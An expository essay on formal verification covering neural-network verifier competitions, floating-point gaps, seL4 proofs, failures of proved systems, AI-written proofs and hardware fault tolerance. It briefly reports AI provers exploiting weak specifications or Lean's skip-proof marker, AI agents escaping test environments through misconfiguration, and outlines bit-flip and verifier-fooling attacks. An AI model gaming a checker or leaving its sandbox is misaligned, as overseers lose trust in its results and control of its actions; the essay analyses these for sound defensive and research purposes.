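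Splitting takes a lot of computation because a network with 300 undecided ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Most of these never arise, and good bounds eliminate many others at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all networks would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades of trying.

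Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a set of test problems by translating logical puzzles into small ReLU networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each network can produce a forbidden output exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so verifying the network also determines whether the puzzle can be solved.

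### From aircraft advisories to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied these ideas to ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system used 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties, one of which is that the network must not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

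The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test. In the 2026 competition, organizers tested four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Three tools solved every case, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample shows that the network violates the specification, but someone then has to work out which of the two is wrong.

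*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The competition grew to eleven teams and 30 sets in 2026. The winning tool that year, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on six of the track's 24 sets show what present methods can handle.

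| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
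| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool resolved every question about a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third unresolved for transformers with under 80,000. This is partly because some questions about the large network allowed only a single pixel to change, the tool had 20 minutes per question for that network instead of 100 seconds, and the transformer questions excluded the easy cases. Architecture also matters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate products badly.

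Most of the image questions concern *robustness*, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by one level out of 255. Robustness to larger changes is hard to obtain. A network trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.0% as both correct and stable under changes of two levels. For a network trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

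Even a perfect score would not cover many changes that matter. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, points out that small changes to each pixel are an artificial threat, while rain, fog and deliberate alterations to the scene affect real images. It adds that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them.

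The sentence filters are the closest thing to a chatbot in the competition's main track. One was trained to recognise people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other to recognise medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. To make the specification, the designers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, treated each resulting list as a point in space, and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The network has to classify every point in the box the same way. It failed for 61% of the boxes. Many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of these failures could be harmless. A new rewording can also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

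### How far to trust the verifiers

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on that input, but a tool that reports that a property holds usually provides nothing to check. Ladner and colleagues therefore accept such a report unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported that all 200 properties held, 77 more than the winner proved. These results were accepted because no other tool produced a valid counterexample, but the designers of the problem set had already removed most of the cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

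It was one of eight tools, out of thirteen, that gave at least one wrong answer or omitted a counterexample. The winner was another, though it did so only once. Problems with known answers help expose such errors. They included Manino's puzzles and a set whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches would miss them.

The runner-up, vibecheck, was written in two months with the help of an AI coding assistant. The organizers recorded no wrong answers from it, which is good evidence that it is correct but not a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach would require a certificate, but in this field the untrusted program is often the verifier itself. The organizers hope to eventually require a checkable proof with every positive answer.

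### Proofs over real numbers

Most verifiers prove results about real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 instead of 1, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more digit than the format has and rounds back to 2²⁴. Even simple functions can lose the properties that mathematicians rely on. SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does.

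An attacker can exploit the difference. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that contain sums like the one above. Each sum's result depends on the computer's precision or the order in which it adds, and later layers use that result to switch to different behaviour. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The proofs were valid for the mathematical network, which differed from the network running on the computer.

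Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a formally verified program could make the same mistake. The program, by Tobler and colleagues, uses a limit on how quickly the network's outputs can change, called the *Lipschitz constant*. Suppose the winning class leads by 3 points and the lead can shrink by at most 8 points per unit of change in the input. A change of 0.3 can then remove at most 2.4 points, so the winning class stays the same. This limit covers the whole network and is usually much higher than necessary, which might have left enough room to absorb rounding errors.

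In practice, the certificates held for ordinary networks except when the changes to an image were too small to matter. Murray found counterexamples only for changes of about two millionths or less. He then altered a network that reads handwritten digits, adding a million to each unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. The two nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding of such large numbers loses decimal places that matter. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% before, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same alteration to a network for small photographs invalidated 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

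His remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the outputs and to require the winning class to lead by that much more. The new method rejected every certificate he had refuted. He proved the theory correct in Rocq, another proof assistant, but his experiments used a separate, unverified Python program. The competition's organizers have also tightened their rules, so a counterexample that works only if one allows for small numerical errors no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof.

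### Proofs that use an explanation

Bound propagation treats a network only as a series of arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, and an accurate explanation should make a proof shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on very small, one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They proved lower bounds on accuracy, the percentage of sequences a network gets right. Unlike the robustness proofs, these bounds allow some failures and do not identify them.

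The longest proof runs the network on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs and gives the exact accuracy. Suppose we know that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight. A simplified version of a shorter proof would take each pair of a largest number and another number, at most 4,096 pairs, work out the most weight the other number could get, and assume the worst about everything else. This proof is much shorter, but it guarantees a lower accuracy because it has to count every sequence that fails this pessimistic test as an error, even if the network gets it right.

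Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. They also found that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is faithful, the guarantee is closer to the true accuracy and the proof takes less computation. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak or useless, but never false. The article cites further work with this method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

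The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Every explanation of a network leaves out small deviations that follow no pattern. Short proofs leave no room to check these one by one, so they must be treated as if they all push in the harmful direction together, and the resulting overestimate grows from one part of the network to the next. The transformers in the study had one layer and lacked components that all large models have. Deeper networks have more places for such errors to build up, which is probably why Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. That might scale better, but it would give up the guarantee, which is the reason to want a proof.

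A more recent approach tries to prove less about a larger model. Interpretability researchers often observe something about one input, for example that a certain part of the network attends mainly to a certain word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such observations from one input to every point in a small neighbourhood around it, for the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The main tests used five text samples. They certified facts about the model's attention near those samples, but not that what it writes is true or safe.

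### What would license a general conclusion

Successful checks of special cases prove nothing about other cases unless something connects them. If a verifier only runs a model and checks its answers, the model may still fail on any input the verifier skips. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that, for language models, such a verifier must try every input in the worst case, which is impossible in practice. General conclusions therefore require assumptions about structure, and several kinds would suffice.

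If a model's output is smooth, meaning it can't change faster than a known rate, a test at one point also covers nearby points, and enough tests cover the whole region. Murray mentions recent work that applies this method to models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that a global limit on the rate of change suits language poorly, because a model has to react sharply to small differences, such as the word "not". The limit also becomes looser with every layer.

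Monotonicity is another special case. If a network's output never falls when an input rises, its largest value over a box of inputs is at the corner where every input is highest, so only that corner needs checking. Training does not guarantee this property. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples for all 50.

Induction, as in the thermostat proof, links the cases at successive time steps. The proof that a shield keeps a system inside a safe set also uses induction, and it requires an environment model that holds at every step.

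The most far-reaching assumption is that the small model *over-approximates* the real system, meaning that everything the real system can do corresponds to something in the model. In the two-state example, A might stand for many real conditions of the machine, with different temperatures and degrees of wear. If none of them can lead to a breakdown without first passing through B, then a proof that the shielded model never breaks down also covers the real machine. If a worn bearing can fail in A, the proof does not apply to the real machine. A small model supports a general conclusion only if it leaves out no relevant danger. This is a claim about the world, so engineers have to support it with measurements and by monitoring the system as it runs.

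None of these assumptions helps with a mistaken reward. The certificate for the two-state world takes the payments of 1 and 2 as given. Suppose the designer chose them by counting how often people use the machine, but staying in B is worth nothing to anyone. Under the true rewards, staying in A is worth 10 and moving to B is worth 0, so the best policy is to stay in A. The values 18 and 20 still pass all three checks, and the planner still provably recommends moving to B. A larger or more accurate model of the machine would not reveal the mistake, because the error is in the specification, which every step of the proof assumes is correct.

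## Proving that classes of security holes are absent

In the two-state world, the specification was wrong because the designer had misjudged what people value. Security engineers can describe many kinds of hole without mentioning values, which makes their specifications easier to write. They also need proofs more than most engineers do, because attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. Excluding a class of security holes means proving that no input can trigger any hole of that kind.

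### From memory safety to noninterference

Suppose a program written in C, the language of most operating-system kernels, stores ten numbers in an array called a, at positions 0 to 9. If the program reads a[12], C doesn't object, and the machine returns whatever lies beyond the end of the array, which might be part of a password. If the program writes to a[12], an attacker who controls the value may be able to corrupt the program's own records and take it over. *Memory safety* rules this out. It is the property that every access stays inside the memory set aside for it, so here the specification is 0 ≤ i ≤ 9 wherever the program uses a[i]. Programmers often meet it with a check:

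```
if (i < 10) r = a[i];
```

If i is never negative, the proof is one step long, because the read happens only when i is below 10.

*Functional correctness* means that a program does exactly what its specification describes. It rules out errors that memory safety allows, such as a sorting program putting numbers in the wrong order. Proofs of functional correctness usually also establish memory safety. Chlipala's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* illustrates this with a program that finds the shortest route through a network. One could try to prove that the program returns a shortest path, some path, or merely a list of points in the network. All three statements are false if an attacker can make the program write past the end of an array, because the attacker can then make it return anything. Proving even the weakest of them therefore rules out the most common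 security holes.

Secrecy needs a different kind of property, *noninterference*, of which Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule was a simple case. The program's public outputs must not depend on its secrets. Write P(s, p) for the public output of a program P with secret input s and public input p. The program has noninterference if

P(s₁, p) = P(s₂, p) for all s₁, s₂ and p.

This three-line program violates it:

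```
output = 0
if secret > 100:
    output = 1
```

The output is 0 if the secret is 50 and 1 if it is 150, so anyone who sees the output learns whether the secret is above 100. The program is memory-safe, and no line copies the secret into the output. Watching one run does not expose the leak either, because the definition compares two runs.

The formula rules out leaks only through what it defines as output. A program that counts from zero up to the secret and then outputs 0 satisfies it, but an observer can estimate the secret from the running time, a leak called a *timing channel*.

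### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a hole in it exposes everything on the machine. In July 2009, a group in Sydney finished the first machine-checked proof of a kernel's code. Their kernel, seL4, is small. Gernot Heiser, one of its creators, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the designers left out everything an ordinary program could do instead, including file systems, networking and device drivers.

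The proof relates the kernel's C code to an abstract specification, which describes what each kernel operation does but not how. It pairs states of the C program with states of the specification and shows that if the two match before an operation, they still match after it. If they match when the kernel has finished starting up, then by induction they match after every later operation, so the C code can do nothing that the specification does not allow.

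The compiler GCC then turns the C code into the machine code that the processor runs. GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines and very likely some bugs. The seL4 team uses automatic tools to prove that the machine code GCC produced behaves as the C proof assumes, so it doesn't have to verify GCC itself. The verified planners in the previous section likewise checked a solver's answers rather than the solver. On processors that these tools support, the proof extends from the specification to the machine code.

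Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, reports that the original proof was 200,000 lines long for 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Heiser (2009) attributes 12 of these to verifying the kernel, 10 to frameworks that other projects could reuse, and 2 to the design, and says the first version in C took two weeks. Testing had found 16 bugs. Verification found about 460 more: 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Experts wrote the specification for a small program they had designed themselves, yet they made nearly as many mistakes in it as in the code.

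The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines. Heiser warns that the effort rises with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much work. By that rule, nobody could have verified a mainstream operating system by hand.

The functional-correctness proof rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and several other classes of security hole in the code it covers. It doesn't show that the specification is good, so the team also proved that the specification enforces isolation. A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a *capability*, a token that the kernel issues and programs cannot forge. Integrity means that no program can change data without this authority, and confidentiality means that none can read data without it. Because the C code follows the specification,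 both properties also hold for the code.

The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference. According to *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), the proof took 3.5 person-years and was finished in November 2012. The theorem applies only if the user turns off the kernel's usual way of passing on interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor, because the kernel doesn't isolate one program's interrupts from another's. Many users would find this restriction severe.

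The team also published a warning that if someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching between programs, two programs could use the registers to exchange messages, and the proof might still succeed. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor for which the team had verified the kernel. The kernel never used a small piece of processor state that helps programs coordinate their access to shared memory, so the hardware model omitted it and the kernel didn't clear it. The theorem remained true of the model, but researchers then began a new proof, over a more detailed model of the processor, to find out whether the kernel failed to clear anything else.

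According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs currently depend on the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the management of caches. They also assume that the hardware behaves as the model predicts and that devices that can write to memory directly do not overwrite the kernel. Two further assumptions are that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker is correct, but the Foundation thinks these are much less likely to cause trouble than the others.

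Events in 2026 support that view. Klein (2009) wrote in the original paper's abstract that the proof covers properties such as "the kernel will never crash". In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a bug that let a program with enough authority crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. The bug was in all earlier versions, including verified ones, and involved cache maintenance, which the proof assumes is correct. A second bug in verified versions let the value of one register pass between programs, and was also in code that the proof assumes is correct. The most serious flaw, which let a virtual machine run its own code inside the kernel, affected only an unverified version for x86 processors. For the next release, 17.0.0, developers audited the parts of verified versions that the proofs leave out. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company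 Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

Since Heiser wrote in March 2026, engineers have completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. They have also proved functional correctness on RISC-V processors for a version of seL4 that guarantees urgent tasks their share of processor time. As of March, the proofs applied only when the kernel ran on a single processor core. Timing channels also remain open. In June, Sison (2026) described the planned remedy in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*. The kernel would divide the shared caches between programs, wipe the remaining processor state at every switch, and wait until a fixed moment before starting the next program. Nobody has finished proving that this works. seL4 already runs in defence systems and in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO.

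### How proved systems have failed

When a proved system fails, the fault lies in the specification, the proof or the trusted base. MIRI's article on mathematical proofs describes a classic example of a gap in the specification, an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 with a proof of security. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Rabin proved that anyone who can undo this step efficiently can also factor n. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

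The argument is short enough to try with n = 77. We pick a number, say 10, and square it. Dividing 100 by 77 leaves a remainder of 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. We then ask someone who can undo the encryption to decrypt 23. That person can't know which of the four we picked, so half the time the answer will be 32 or 45. Subtracting 10 from 45 gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and subtracting 10 from 32 gives 22, which shares the factor 11. If the answer is 10 or 67, we pick another number and try again.

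Rabin meant this as a reason to believe that no attacker could decrypt. But the owner of the key can decrypt, and Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker might trick the owner into decrypting numbers of the attacker's choice. The attacker could then break the scheme by following the steps of the proof. The proof is valid, but the security requirement left out attackers who could obtain decryptions. Cryptographers now address this omission by proving security against *chosen-ciphertext attacks*. An attacker may not even need the decrypted message. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts.

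Faulty proofs are the second cause. MIRI's example is a digital signature scheme called OMS, which Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof checker would have rejected the invalid step.

Failures of the trusted base are harder to anticipate. Security proofs usually treat a computer as something that takes inputs and returns outputs, but a real one also draws power and gives off radiation, and attackers have recovered secrets by measuring both. The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, works even on code like the one-line array check above. To save time, a modern processor predicts that the check will succeed and starts reading a[i] before the check finishes. If i is 12, the processor discards the value,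 but the read has already changed the cache, and an attacker can detect the change by timing later reads. Murray and van Oorschot use almost the same line of code to make this point. The proof that the program never reads beyond the array is valid in any model where processors don't start reads before the check finishes.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked systematically for such failures in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They reviewed the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

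| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A verifier that received a signal from the operating system could approve an incorrect program |
| Unverified code linking the system to its network and disks | 11 | A client of Verdi could hide a second command inside a request |
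| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Of the 16 bugs, 14 were in the trusted base, mostly in a few hundred lines that connected verified code to unverified code. In one case, Verdi's programmers had assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a whole request, and the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived.

The zero in the last row is the best evidence in this section that verification works. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. They found many such errors among the known bugs of mature unverified systems. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the recent bugs in verified versions of seL4 were also in the code around the proof. Engineers can use this pattern by testing that code hardest. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit that does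 so, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Verified code written by AI

Little software comes with a proof because proofs take so much work, twenty-five person-years for one small kernel. If AI systems can write the proofs, people may have far less work to do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12,504 formal specifications. The success rates that Tegmark reported, from 82% in Dafny down to 27% in Lean, come from this paper. In one typical task, the specification requires a function that takes two binary numbers, written as lists of zeros and ones, and returns their sum in the same form. The language model has to write both the function and the proof. If the checker rejects the attempt, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

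Part of the gap between languages comes from the tools. Dafny and Verus, the verifier used for Rust, pass many proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write out much more of the proof. Models' success rate on the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct also rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

By May 2026, results in Lean had nearly caught up on these problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications. The model could search Lean's mathematical library and had up to 50 calls per problem. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 27%, because the 423 problems are only part of the benchmark. But Yao also ran newer models with the 2025 method and found that, without extended reasoning, the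 leading American ones did about as well as their predecessors. The extra attempts and the library search therefore seem to explain much of the gain.

Most of the benchmark's tasks involve a single function, while a kernel has hundreds that depend on one another. Yao concludes that researchers now need harder problems taken from modern code. High scores on small functions don't show that a model could verify an operating system, but they suggest that writing proofs will soon be less of an obstacle than specifying what to prove.

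### Who checks the specification

Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to compare translated specifications with their originals, then inspected a random sample themselves. A handful of the sampled specifications had trivial solutions. If a sorting function's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, for instance, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

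A human programmer given the weaker specification will probably still write a proper sorting function, because everybody knows what sorting is for. An AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work has no such safeguard. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for several ways of cheating, including a marker that makes Lean accept a step without proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to accept proofs from untrusted AI systems therefore needs a strict checker and a specification without gaps, since an untrusted system may exploit a weakness in either.

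No tool can fully close those gaps. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Heiser explains that this is because people's expectations are informal and a proof can only compare one formal statement with another. But engineers can make mistakes in a specification easier to find by trying to prove that it has properties they care about, as the seL4 team did with integrity and confidentiality. If such a proof fails, something is wrong with the specification or with the engineers' understanding of it.

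Chlipala points out that a processor's manual may be thousands of pages long and full of errors, and so may a formal version of it. If engineers verify the processor and the software separately against that formal version, then combine the two proofs, the final theorem covers only the machine's inputs and outputs. A serious error in the formal manual would have made one of the proofs fail. The outermost specification is therefore the only specification left in the trusted base.

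Someone still has to read the theorem that was proved. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported needing about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. Few of the people who rely on a verified system will spend that week, and most couldn't understand the theorem if they did. Murray and van Oorschot compare the assumptions behind a proof to the fine print of an insurance policy, which policyholders tend to read only after a disaster.

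### Protecting an AI and protecting everyone else

Security specialists want more of this work for AI systems. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field should do first. Research on generating secure code came fifth in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, including a start-up that sells tools for overseeing AI agents. They disclose this, and the research organization RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

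The ninth priority is meant to prevent dangerous actions by an AI, such as copying data out without permission. Verified isolation can prevent some of these actions. Suppose an AI agent runs on seL4, next to a camera driver that an intruder has taken over. If the system's designers have given the driver no authority over the agent's memory, the intruder can't use the driver to alter the agent's goal function. Similarly, the agent can't read a file for which it holds no capability.

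Suppose the designers allow the agent to send email, and it sends a fraudulent one. The agent had permission to use the email channel, so the kernel has worked as specified. The same would be true if the designers had granted that permission by mistake, because the isolation proofs assume that people have configured the system correctly. For the same reason, no proof about isolation code covers the incidents in 2026 in which AI agents left their test environments through misconfiguration. To prove that the agent harms nobody, someone would have to define harm and model the people and machines that its messages reach.

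## Proving resilience to hardware errors

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware behaves as modelled. But a stray particle, an ageing circuit or an attacker can change a stored bit or corrupt a calculation, and the program then continues with the wrong value. A proof of resilience includes such faults in the environment model and shows that the system still meets its specification as long as the faults stay within stated limits.

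### What one bit can change

Computers often store a number in 32 bits, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction).

For 1.0, the sign bit is 0, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 127, or 01111111 in binary. Flipping the last bit of the fraction gives about 1.0000001, which hardly matters. Flipping the sign bit gives −1.0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11111111, which represents infinity when the fraction is 0.

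Suppose an agent's goal function is w × u, where u measures how good an outcome is and w is stored in memory as 1.0. If a bit flip changes w to −1.0, the ranking of outcomes reverses, and the equally capable agent now seeks the worst outcome it can reach. If a bit flip instead makes w infinite, all outcomes with a positive u get the same score. A goal function spread over millions of parameters is less vulnerable, because most single bit flips would change it only slightly.

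*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a programming mistake that has already caused a reversal of this kind. The researchers were training a language model to continue stories in ways people would rate as positive and happy, and a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model still wrote fluently while it was trained toward the lowest ratings. Raters had been instructed to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

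Error-correcting hardware would not have caught this, because every bit in memory was exactly as the programmers had written it.

### Correcting a flipped bit

An error-correcting code stores extra bits from which a circuit can work out what has changed. Richard Hamming's (7,4) code, published in 1950, stores four bits of data in seven. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

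- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

To store 1011, we put 1, 0, 1 and 1 in the data positions. The checks then require 0 in position 1, 1 in position 2 and 0 in position 4, so memory holds 0110011. Suppose position 5 flips, which gives 0110111. Checks 1 and 4 now cover three ones each and fail, while check 2 covers four and passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 5, so the circuit flips position 5 back.

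This always works for a single flip, because each position belongs to exactly those checks whose numbers add up to it. For example, position 7 belongs to all three checks, and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

The code can't correct two flips. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 2 fail, and the circuit changes position 3, which was correct. The data now read 0101 instead of 1011, with three wrong bits instead of two. Adding an eighth bit that makes the total number of ones even lets the circuit detect two flips, though it can't repair them. After two flips, the total is still even but some checks fail. Three flips still look like one, and the circuit miscorrects them.

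A code of this kind protects stored data but not calculations. If a processor adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, memory will store the 5 with valid check bits.

### Majority votes

Engineers can protect calculations by running three copies and taking the majority answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote can fail only if at least two copies are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the failure rate is at most

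3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in a thousand, that is about 3 in a million. The benefit depends on p being small. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5, no better than a single copy.

Independence between the copies matters even more. Suppose 1% of each copy's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power dip, that makes all three copies wrong at once. The shared cause alone then defeats the vote 10 times in a million, and the total rises to about 13 in a million, more than four times the figure for independent copies. If every failure has a shared cause, the rate returns to one in a thousand, the same as for a single copy, and the two extra copies add no protection. Voting would not have caught the reversed reward, because all three copies of that program would have agreed. The circuit that counts the votes also belongs to the trusted base unless engineers replicate it too.

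Copies of a program should produce the same result, so when one copy's result differs from all the others, that is good evidence of a fault. Meta uses this to find faulty graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most large AI models. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's system compares every pair of GPUs in a machine, identifies the one whose results differ from all the others, and takes the whole machine out of service. When Meta used the check to screen machines before training, it caught more than twice as much corruption as the chip vendor's tool.

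### Programs proved fault-tolerant

Software can also protect itself on unreliable hardware. This program keeps two copies of its data and compares the results before it prints anything:

```
x1 = a1 + b1
x2 = a2 + b2
if x1 != x2: stop
print x1
```

To prove anything about the program, we need a *fault model*, the part of the environment model that lists which faults can occur. A common choice is at most one bit flip per run, anywhere in the data. One flip can spoil x1 or x2 but not both, so the comparison fails and the program stops. But if x1 flips after the comparison and before the print, the program prints a wrong number. To prevent this, the hardware has to compare and print in a single protected step. A flip in the *program counter*, which holds the address of the next instruction, could also make the processor skip the comparison.

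An optimising compiler is another danger, since it may delete one of the two identical sums to save time, so it makes sense to check the machine-level code after compilation. A *type system* can do this automatically. In ordinary programming, types prevent errors such as adding a number to a name. Here they can mark every value as belonging to the first copy or the second. The rules forbid calculations that mix the two copies, and let the program print only when it supplies one value from each. Walker and colleagues presented a typed assembly language for faulty hardware in 2007.

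The goal is to prove that, in any run with at most one bit flip, every program that passes the type checker either prints what it would have printed without the fault or stops before printing anything wrong. With three copies, the program could continue instead of stopping.

*Type-Directed Compilation for Fault-Tolerant Non-Interference* (2014) proves a similar result about secrecy. A flipped bit in an address can make a program publish a password instead of a greeting, even if the program satisfies noninterference on perfect hardware. The paper's type system translates programs from a very small language into assembly code that satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference even when transient faults occur. The proof assumes that the program counter and the memory holding the code never fail, but that everything else may.

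A limit of one flipped bit is optimistic for modern chips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to inject faults into a detailed model of a GPU, and most of the resulting bit-flip errors flipped more than one bit. Several flips in one stored word can defeat a Hamming code, but the program above needs only one of its two copies to be right, so it stops whether x1 has one wrong bit or twenty.

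### Neural networks with flipped bits

Attackers can flip bits on purpose. In the *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads the same rows of memory repeatedly until electrical leakage changes bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to access. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin et al., 2019) describes how to choose which bits of a neural network to target. The search finds the most damaging bits in each layer, compares the layers, flips the worst candidates and repeats. A few flips chosen this way could ruin a network's accuracy.

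A *quantised* network limits the damage from a flipped bit by storing its parameters as small integers, each of which it multiplies by a fixed step size when it runs. In eight bits, 85 is 01010101. Flipping the sign bit subtracts 128 and gives −43, and no single flip can change the integer by more than that. In a 32-bit floating-point number, one flip can turn 0.078125 into about 2.7 × 10³⁷. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, argue that floating-point networks are so easy to break this way that verifying them is hardly worth the effort. Quantised networks are safer but still vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which attackers needed, on average, only one well-chosen flip.

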